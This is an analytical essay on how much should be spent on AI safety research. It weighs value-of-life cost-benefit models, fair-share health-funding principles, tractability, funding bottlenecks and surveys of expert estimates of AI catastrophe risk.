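Jones's basic point about the value of life does not depend on the model. At $10 million per life, a 1 percent risk of death for 330 million Americans is a loss of $33 trillion. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would cost $1 trillion and would pay for itself if it removed about 3 percent of that risk. In Jones's baseline, the same spending would remove only about 1 percent of the risk.

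The case for $100 billion a year therefore holds only if spending is about three times as effective as Jones assumed. That is a modest difference, given that the assumption was a guess. Jones's formula also makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the hundredth billion. In a small field, the first extra money could go to the most promising projects and achieve more than the average.

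Gan assumes that research has a much stronger effect. In this model, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, and the customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. If AI development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the extra research lowers it to 14 percent, and a 75 percent risk falls to 51 percent. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario built on judgements about the risk, so they are not evidence that Jones's figure is too low, though they illustrate how far apart two reasonable-looking assumptions can be.

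Jones's totals also cover much more than research. During the pandemic, the cost of mitigation was mostly lost output, and slowing AI would have a similar cost. Jones's slides list slower development and a focus on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible strategies. Lashkari doubts that mitigation can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, and notes that investment in AI was itself only about 1 percent of American GDP at the time. The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* nevertheless presents Jones's range, $290 billion a year and up, as the amount the United States should spend on AI safety.

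### What a complete remedy would be worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at even larger sums in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity at the moment when AI takes over the world's important decisions. In their scenario, the economy grows extremely fast if the AI shares human goals, and humanity dies out if it does not. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make the good outcome certain.

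The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, if growth is 30 percent a year after the takeover and the discount rate is 3 percent. About half of the loss from extinction is that future growth, and the other half is the value of life at today's standard of living.

Growiec and Prettner also try much lower risks. They assume a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance that an AI that starts with good goals goes wrong and causes extinction after 50 years. The planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption, whichever growth and discount rates they used. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

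They link this last result to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01 percent, and say that even someone with his view should accept the 10 percent. But the calculation assumes that an AI takeover has already happened, and its inputs then give a 2 percent chance of doom. The overall probability in their LeCun scenario is much lower because they give a takeover only a 1 in 200 chance, so someone who held that view would pay far less today.

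The planner is also paying to remove all of the risk. Research that removed a tenth of it would be worth much less, and Growiec and Prettner do not model how much of the risk research can remove. Their figures are useful for measuring what is at stake but not for setting a research budget.

### Whether the lives of people alive today are enough

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the ordinary cost-benefit test, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, is enough to justify much more spending to prevent catastrophes. Many arguments about extinction rely instead on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think these are the wrong arguments to put to governments because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction,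 which voters would not accept.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For its probability they use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

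1. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

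The package passes the test, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the money in the package is for preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade, or about $1 billion a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the sum Jones recommends. Using the same cautious figures as in the list, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000.

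This argument is more robust than Jones's model. Nobody has measured the effect of AI safety research on the risk of catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley's estimate for their package is also a judgement. But to reject the $10 billion, a sceptic has to argue that it would make almost no difference or that the risk is far smaller than Ord thinks. The argument gives much less support to a budget in the hundreds of billions, because the later money would have to be nearly as effective as the first, and Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns.

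Economists can also explain why spending might stay too low even if everyone accepted these numbers. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down loses out while its competitors carry on and the danger remains. Shulman and Thornley see the same problem among citizens and politicians. Anyone who works to prevent a catastrophe carries much of the burden but gets only a small part of the benefit, since everyone else is safer too.

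### The call for one third of AI research budgets

The best-known funding target is at least a third of AI research and development budgets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed it to large technology companies and public funders, but did not base it on a cost-benefit calculation. The 25 signatories included several of the most prominent AI researchers, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

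The signatories gave two main reasons for the increase. Companies can make AI more capable by using more computing power, but the signatories did not expect this to solve safety problems, and thought that some might need breakthroughs. They also estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that because so little work had been done, more research might well make progress. That is a claim about tractability, meaning how far extra work can be expected to reduce a problem. They added that technical work might not solve everything in time.

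Neither reason shows why the share should be one third. Bengio and colleagues explained the figure only by calling it comparable to spending on capabilities. The target also covers a wide range of work, including research on bias and on the values of different populations, so a company could meet it while doing little about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's earlier pledge of 20 percent of its computing power was the closest any large company came to such a target, and the company has since dissolved the team that was to use it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused it, and later raising the share to about 25 percent.

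Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the proposal would also require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the 25 percent of their computing power set aside for safety. A company that secretly used this share for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Another 70 percent would have to serve outside customers, leaving about 5 percent for capability research. Safety research would then get five times as much computing power as capability research, partly because the plan deliberately slows capability research. As with the one-third target, the AI Futures Project offers the 25 percent as an example and does not calculate it from the size of the risk.

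### Whether the money would save more lives in global health

A donor could accept that AI safety passes a cost-benefit test and still object that other causes do far more good per dollar. The charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. Jones's calculation allows spending up to $10 million per life, which is 2,000 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the gap, because $10 million is the most a US agency would pay to save a life, not the cost of saving one through AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's package gives a fairer comparison. Lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, which at a cost of $400 billion is $80,000 per life. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, it is $16,000. Global health is still cheaper, but by a factor of between 3 and 16 rather than 2,000.

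The AI part of the package might do better or worse than the average. To save lives for $5,000 each, the $10 billion would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. That is a much larger reduction than the 1 in 65,000 that would satisfy a US agency, and nobody knows whether AI safety research can achieve it. Donors who also care about future generations can accept a smaller reduction, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The $5,000 figure applies to the best opportunities available now, and it would rise if donors tried to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

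How much the objection matters also depends on whose money it is. A philanthropist can choose freely between malaria nets and AI research, and so has good reason to compare them. The US Department of Transportation, whose main estimate of the value of a life is $11.8 million, does not reject a road barrier because the same money would save more people abroad. If governments rejected AI safety spending on those grounds, they would have to apply the same test to almost all safety spending in rich countries. When an AI company cuts its safety budget, the money is more likely to go to capability research than to malaria nets.

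## The case that money should follow what it can achieve

A donor who compares malaria nets with AI research wants to know what the next dollar would achieve in each. Some people think funders should use this test to allocate all research money. On their view, a large burden does not by itself justify a large budget.

This position leaves open whether AI safety gets too little money. Someone who holds it may want a much larger budget if they think the research works, or a smaller one if they do not. They object only to concluding that an enormous risk justifies an enormous budget without first estimating tractability.

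### When funding should follow burden

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget among several problems. Problem *i* causes a burden B(i) and receives x(i) dollars. The first dollars usually go to the most promising projects and later dollars achieve less. A logarithm is a simple way to describe this:

benefit = k(i) × B(i) × ln x(i)

Here k(i) is the tractability of problem i. Each doubling of funding removes a further k(i) × ln 2 of the burden, or about 0.7 × k(i). If k(i) is 0.01, going from $10 million to $20 million removes about 0.7 percent of the burden, and so does going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

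The funder has found the best division when the next dollar would do equal good everywhere. If it would do more good for one problem than for another, the funder should move it there. The good done by the next dollar is the slope of the benefit curve, k(i) × B(i) / x(i). Setting this equal for all problems gives

share of problem i = k(i) × B(i) / (sum of k × B over all problems)

If every problem has the same tractability, *k* cancels out and each problem's share of the money equals its share of the burden, which is the fair-share principle. If tractability differs, the money should not be divided by burden alone.

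Take a budget of $100 million and two diseases. The larger one causes 800,000 DALYs a year and has a *k* of 0.01. The smaller one causes 200,000 DALYs and has a *k* of 0.04. Burden times tractability is 8,000 for both, so each should get half the money:

| Division of the budget | Larger disease | Smaller disease | DALYs removed by $1 million more for the larger | DALYs removed by $1 million more for the smaller |
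|---|---|---|---|---|
| By burden | $80 million | $20 million | 100 | 400 |
| By burden × tractability | $50 million | $50 million | 160 | 160 |

Compared with the first division, the second adds about 3,760 DALYs among patients with the larger disease and averts about 7,330 among patients with the smaller one. Even so, the regression described earlier would show the smaller disease as overfunded.

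The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. If value grows with the logarithm of funding, doubling a problem's money halves the value of the next dollar. If doubling cut that value by 72 percent instead, then even with equal tractability the best budget would have a slope of about 0.55, almost exactly what Ballreich and colleagues found at NIH. If doubling cut it by only 29 percent, the best slope would be 2, and the diseases with the largest burdens should get far more than their fair share. So a slope below 1 does not show that NIH divides its money badly unless we also know that returns diminish slowly.

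If a funder knows nothing about tractability and has no reason to think large problems are harder or easier than small ones, they have to use the same expected *k* for every problem. This leads back to the fair-share principle, so ignorance about tractability is a reason for funding to follow burden.

Jones's formula for AI spending has the same structure, with a guessed "effectiveness" of 0.01 in place of *k*. People who call AI safety far underfunded and people who want money to follow results can therefore agree on the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much anyone knows about *k*.

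### The dispute over fair shares

The philosopher Philip Kitcher and his colleagues developed the fair-share principle in response to the 10/90 gap. He never proposed funding by burden alone. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) quotes the principle, which begins with the words "waiving considerations of tractability". Kitcher wrote that many diseases of the poor get about a hundredth of their fair share. Differences in tractability could hardly justify a gap of that size, because under the formula above, research on those diseases would have to be about a hundred times less productive than research on others.

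Kitcher and James Flory also suggested a way to set the size of the whole budget, which shares alone do not determine. Rich countries could keep funding for cancer research at about its current level and raise funding for other diseases until each was in proportion to it. This works only if the current level for cancer is about right.

Other philosophers accept the condition about tractability and ask whether proportional funding would be fair even when it holds. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, tests this with an imaginary population of 100 patients and a research budget of $12 million. Each $1 million spent on a disease averts one DALY for every patient who has it. In one version, 75 patients each bear 40 DALYs from a severe disease, and 25 each bear 20 from a milder one. Proportional funding gives $10.3 million to the severe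 disease and $1.7 million to the mild one, and leaves a total burden of 2,685 DALYs. Giving all $12 million to the severe disease would leave 2,600, and the sickest patients would also be better off.

From this and three other versions, Millum concludes that funding should be proportional to a burden that counts severe disease more heavily. He bases this on a moderate form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. In some rich countries, for example, lung cancer causes about as many DALYs as low back pain. Back pain is far more common but much less severe for each patient, so Millum would give more money to lung cancer if the scientific opportunities were equal.

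The loss of efficiency in Millum's example comes from assuming that returns never diminish. If each patient's benefit instead grew with the logarithm of the money, the most efficient division would be $9 million for the severe disease and $3 million for the mild one, which gives the severe disease less than its proportional share. The extra weight for severe disease therefore has to rest on the ethical argument. Many people share the underlying value, and Millum cites surveys in which most respondents would rather help someone who is badly off than give the same benefit to someone who is better off. Millum leaves open how much more weight the worst off should get.

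Millum also argues that because research takes years to have an effect, a funder should look at the burden people will face when the results arrive rather than today's burden. The World Health Organization, for example, expected dementia's share of the world's deaths to rise from 3.5 percent in 2016 to 7.1 percent in 2060. By the same reasoning, a funder can count a catastrophe that has not killed anyone yet, such as one caused by AI, though the dementia forecast rests on much better data.

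Millum also argues that a funder should take account of what others spend. In 2018, the British government gave cancer 13.2 percent of the research money it could assign to a disease, while cancer caused 19.7 percent of the country's DALYs in 2016. Including charities raises cancer's share of the money to about 26 percent, so cancer looks underfunded only when government money is counted alone. In the formula, *x* is the total from all funders, because one funder's next dollar is less valuable when others have already paid for the best projects.

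Wang raises several further objections to the fair-share principle. One again concerns severity. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37 percent of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8 percent, so the principle would give the two groups almost the same research money. Another concerns cost, which differs from tractability. Scientists may know exactly how to research radioactive cancer drugs but still need very expensive raw materials. The *k* in the formula covers both cost and tractability because it measures results per dollar, but a funder who considers only tractability will overlook cost.

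Research may also be the wrong remedy for some of the harm. Road injuries cause 2 to 3 percent of the world's DALYs, but Wang does not think they should get 2 to 3 percent of the health research budget, because governments can prevent many of them with better roads, lower speed limits and seat belt laws. Similarly, if regulation or slower development would reduce AI risk more cheaply than research, a large risk would justify spending on those measures first.

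Wang mainly objects that burden figures assign each death to one immediate cause, such as lung cancer, which favours biomedical research over work on smoking or poverty. Wang still thinks the fair-share principle would probably make health research fairer if funders used it as a starting point for discussion and counted these wider causes. Neither Wang nor Millum defends the current distribution. The difficulty, as Millum puts it, is to distinguish between a justified deviation and a problematic mismatch. To do that, a funder needs to know what research money achieves.

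### What research money has bought in medicine

Measuring the return to research money is hard because funders try to pick promising fields. If cancer research gets more money and then produces more drugs, the money may have led to the drugs, or NIH may have funded the field because it already expected them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) found a way to separate these two explanations in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*.

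They used a quirk in NIH's funding rules. About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic such as cell signalling, score the applications. NIH's 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is hardly better than one just below it, but only the first gets a grant.

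Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off, about half of which should win. In some years a field, such as cell signalling in cancer, happened to have more than half of its borderline applications above the cut-off, and so received a windfall. These windfalls look random, because they were not related to the field's windfalls in the years before or after, or to how much it received for applications that were not borderline.

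The researchers then traced the grants to the papers they funded, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. They also counted patents on closely related subjects that cited no NIH work, in case public money had replaced research that companies would have done anyway. An extra $10 million for a field led to 2.7 more company patents in total. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), put this increase at 2.3. In the published version, 2.3 is the number of extra patents that directly cite the funded work.

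This is good evidence that research money produces something, although the estimate's margin of error is wide, running from about zero to more than 5 patents. Simpler comparisons, which control for differences between fields but don't use the windfalls, gave similar or somewhat higher figures with much smaller margins. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that public money reduced company research overall.

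At least half of the new patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to fund. This makes it hard to calculate *k* disease by disease, because some of the benefit of cancer research will appear in the figures for ageing or infection. Patents are also only an indirect measure of health benefits. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million of NIH money leads to roughly $14 million to $28 million in later drug sales, but they decline to give a single rate of return, and sales do not measure how many people a drug has helped.

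*Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues, 2022) compared the NIH's total spending on each of 38 diseases from 2006 to 2017 with the percentage change in American DALYs over the same years. The relationship was close to zero and far from statistically significant. If research money reduced burden at a similar rate for every disease, the diseases with the most funding should have improved the most.

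The result does not show that the research failed. New treatments can take decades to develop, so much of the change in burden before 2017 came from research funded before 2006, and much of the research funded after 2006 had not yet had an effect. The delay also differs between diseases by an unknown amount. In addition, funding rises when a disease gets worse. Drug use disorders grew much worse during the opioid epidemic and NIH increased funding in response, which makes the research look useless or even harmful in such a comparison.

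Nimgaonkar and colleagues tried to allow for the delay by comparing NIH's spending on each disease in 2007 with its DALYs in 2017. They found a positive relationship and took it as a sign that research helps. But it means that diseases that received more money in 2007 caused more harm ten years later. The simplest explanation is that the same diseases had large burdens and large budgets in both years.

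Among individual diseases, HIV/AIDS improved the most relative to its funding. In the United States, annual deaths from the disease fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, largely because of antiretroviral drugs that came out of heavy investment in the 1980s and 1990s. HIV/AIDS research may therefore have been among the best uses of NIH's money, at least in those decades, even though it looked the most overfunded relative to disease burden. Whether it still is depends on what additional funding would achieve now that good drugs exist.

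So even in medicine, with decades of spending records and death registers, nobody has a reliable table of tractability by disease. That weakens the tractability view as a practical rule. Its supporters are right that burden alone is not enough to decide funding, but in most cases they cannot provide a reliable estimate of tractability.

### Whether AI safety can use more money

Extra money achieves little if a field lacks the people to use it. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of people can find and check projects for them. Coefficient Giving expected to recommend about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funder alone. A new grantmaker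 would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire, the money would usually be held for another year.

The post is a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage. A reader challenged the claim in the comments, naming five organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo, that the reader said could each use an extra $10 million. The reader also said that another funder hires temporary grantmakers who study the field for a month or two and then give away millions. If that works, the shortage should be easy to fix.

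The grantmaker gave several reasons why good organisations can still lack money. Some want to depend less on one funder, and others are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. Some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The last reason is direct evidence of diminishing returns, since the funder already turns down projects it considers worthwhile. The other reasons are delays that more staff or more funders could remove.

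Researchers are a second possible bottleneck. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI reliability and security research, suggests that low investment may partly reflect a shortage of specialists and poor access to advanced models. The remedies in the survey include scholarships, free access for poorly funded groups and early access for outside researchers. Most of these cost money, but they also take time, so a funder who doubles grants in one year should expect less from the added money than one who doubles them over five years.

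These limits bear more on how fast the field should grow than on how large it should eventually be. But a catastrophe in the next few years would leave little time for slow growth, so people who expect one have the most reason to worry about the bottlenecks.

### Research that companies have little reason to fund

AI companies have money, researchers and full access to their own models, but they may still do too little safety research, even if it is valuable. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains why.

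Exploratory research costs a lot before it produces anything, and competitors can copy the result. Suppose a new way to keep AI systems under control would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $60 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $300 million, but no company would pay for it alone. The public would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but no company could charge for that. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers, and these benefits are the usual reason for public research grants.

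The argument applies only to some safety research. Companies have spent heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it makes their products better. Trout expects more exploratory research to be undersupplied, such as work on designs that could be mathematically proven safe. As evidence of general neglect, Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But the claim about exploratory work rests mainly on economic theory, and Trout says only that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply.

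If Trout is right, companies will have left some good projects undone, so outside money has a better chance of finding them. It should go to exploratory work rather than to improvements that companies would make anyway, because a grant that replaces company spending achieves nothing extra. Azoulay and colleagues found little such replacement in drug research, but that may not hold for AI, where a few companies do much of the work.

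Government grants are the standard remedy. Trout proposes another, a law that would require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. This insurer would pay for accidents at any member company, so it would benefit from safety research that helps all of them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, admits that the insurer would probably not fund entirely new ways of building AI.

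### A model of what more computing power would achieve

Gan provides the most explicit model for the main question of how much extra safety research would lower the risk. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. In the model, an AI company gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Danger grows as the AI becomes more capable, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

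Knowledge grows faster with more computing power, but with strongly diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no computing power of its own, because a company learns from studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

This gives the following speeds, the last two of which come from a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026):

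| Share of computing power for safety | Compared with 5% | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 time | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2 times | 1.21 |
| 14.8% | 3 times | 1.36 |
| 55% | 11 times | 2.16 |
| 100% | 20 times | 2.74 |

Tripling the computing power thus speeds up learning by only 36 percent. Even so, the extra research produces the large drops in risk mentioned earlier, from 75 to 51 percent in one version of the scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in the other. One reason is that Gan has the company do more of the extra safety research near the start, since knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows.

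The other reason is that Gan assumed how productive safety research is instead of estimating it from data. The AI Futures Project had judged that a strict safety regime could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and set the productivity of the research so that the model would give the same reduction. Gan writes that this choice "makes safety research productive" and that the numbers show what the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. Someone who expected a pause to lower the probability by less would calculate a smaller effect from the extra computing power.

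Gan uses the model mainly to ask who should give up the computing power. Taking it from customers deprives them of services but keeps development on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also prolongs the danger at each stage and delays better products. Taking it from customers does less harm if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the computing power once development is complete, because they would lose a lot from any delay. If they could use less, capability research should contribute as well.

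The answer changes if capability research uses more than 64 percent of the computing power, because a cut then causes less delay for each unit it frees. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research is the smaller sacrifice, however much customers could use. This matters for the tractability view because any measure of what a dollar achieves has to account for what people give up.

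Both versions of the scenario assume, as both sides of the funding debate tend to, that tractability is the same whatever the size of the risk. Whether the initial risk is 75 percent or 25 percent, the extra research removes a little under half of the cumulative danger (the monthly risks added together), so the larger risk justifies more spending. But many people who put the risk very high do so because they think the technical problem is very hard, and a given amount of research makes less progress on a very hard problem. Their high estimate of the risk should come with a low estimate of *k*, and the two partly cancel out. Someone who fears AI because companies neglect easy precautions can consistently hold that both are high.

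### What safety grants have produced

Past grants should offer some evidence about *k*. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that ten years of grants have shown that philanthropy "can meaningfully reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI". It groups its examples into work that makes AI progress more visible, technical and other safeguards, and efforts to build up the field. Coefficient Giving also tells other donors that it can usually offer them projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar of its main funder's money.

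The funder made these judgements about its own grants, in an appeal for money. The factor of 2 to 5 only compares some AI safety grants with others, so it would be the same whether all of them lowered the risk a great deal or hardly at all. It does suggest that the value of a dollar depends on who gives it, which fits the point that some organisations want more than one funder.

Grants can also do harm. One reader commented on the post about grantmakers that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The formula at the start of this section cannot represent a harmful grant, because it treats more money as always helpful. If some safety grants speed up dangerous development, the average *k* will be lower than an estimate based only on the successes.

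A funder can count the papers, trained researchers and new organisations that its grants have paid for, much as Azoulay and colleagues counted patents. Showing that these reduced the risk is harder than in medicine. Deaths from HIV fell, and doctors could see which drugs the surviving patients had taken. If no AI catastrophe happens, observers will not know whether safety research prevented it or the danger was small all along.

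### How tractable the risk would have to be

Even without a measured *k*, we can calculate how large it must be to justify more spending. Suppose there is a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone within ten years, and that the world spends $1 billion a year to reduce it, about what Coefficient Giving expected to recommend in AI grants in 2026. The expected loss to Americans alone is again $33 trillion, and spending over the ten years is $10 billion. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth *k* × $33 trillion / $10 billion, or 3,300 × *k* dollars. More spending passes a US agency's test if *k* is above 0.0003, so doubling the money would have to remove at least 0.02 percent of the risk.

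A donor who could save a life for $5,000 through global health charities faces a much stricter test. A 1 percent risk to 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and AI safety matches the charities only if *k* is above 0.025, which means that doubling the money would have to remove at least 1.7 percent of the risk.

Jones's guess of 0.01 falls between these two values. At that level of tractability, the US government should spend more on AI safety, while a donor who counts only people alive today should give to global health. If the risk is 10 percent, the donor's threshold falls to 0.0025, and the donor should choose AI safety too. If counting the companies' own spending brings the world total to $10 billion a year, each threshold is ten times as high. At a 1 percent risk, the government should then spend more only if *k* is at least 0.003.

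## The case that AI risk cannot yet be given a usable number

The thresholds just calculated assume a risk of 1 or 10 percent, and nobody has measured either figure. Researchers estimate disease burden from past deaths and illness, but even a complete list of deaths caused by AI so far would help little. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few such deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

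Sceptics variously conclude from this that the risk is low, that nobody knows how large it is, or that the available estimates should not guide public budgets. People often treat these claims as one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Very unlikely" is itself an estimate, and it needs evidence just as an estimate of 10 percent does. If the evidence is too weak to support any estimate, it cannot support a low one.

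The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a justified estimate of the risk, and that governments should therefore not base policy on one. Their argument does not depend on the risk being low. They do not object to forecasts as academic work or as help for private companies. But a government has to justify burdensome policies to people who disagree with those policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it cannot do that with a number that nobody can explain. They consider three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a reliable model, and the forecaster's record.

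### Past cases and tested models

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call this group of similar drivers a reference class. Choosing the group is always partly a judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate. Before 2015, no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could still learn something from other failed negotiations or from countries that had left international agreements.

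To estimate the risk from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

An unprecedented risk can still be given a usable number if there is a good model of it. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the probability. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

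AI risk has no model comparable to the one for asteroids. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, they would help predict when such an AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

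### Whether a forecaster's record helps

A forecaster with no past cases or model to rely on can still ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting human extinction. They also argue that ordinary forecasting scores cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates rare risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always states the true probability, and the other does too, except when it is below 1 percent, in which case the forecast is 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

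These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, almost all of them about ordinary events, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1 percent, about a thousand questions would be enough under either rule, which is demanding but possible. Detecting a forecaster who never went below 0.01 percent would take about 100,000. So testing forecasts of rare events is less hopeless than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least for risks near 1 percent. Their other objection still holds, because a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods may know nothing about AI.

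### How wording changes the answers of AI researchers

The most widely cited estimates come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. To see how much wording matters, they gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

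| What would cause the extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The words "inability to control" probably brought a particular danger to mind.

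The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If a government setting a budget treated every respondent as equally credible, it would calculate expected harm from the mean, and the result would be about three times as large as one based on the median.

Wording had an even larger effect on members of the public. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since many have already thought about the subject, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers' answers are not a reliable guide to the truth, although they regard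 these researchers as among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a slightly changed version of the first question in the table, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent before the event. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Individual experts' estimates vary even more widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99 percent, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

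### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gave people time to think beyond the first reactions that a survey records. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, biological risks or nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They explained their forecasts, discussed them in teams and could earn money by persuading others, which gave them a reason to listen to each other.

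Narayanan and Kapoor, who call it the best exercise of its kind, quote these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

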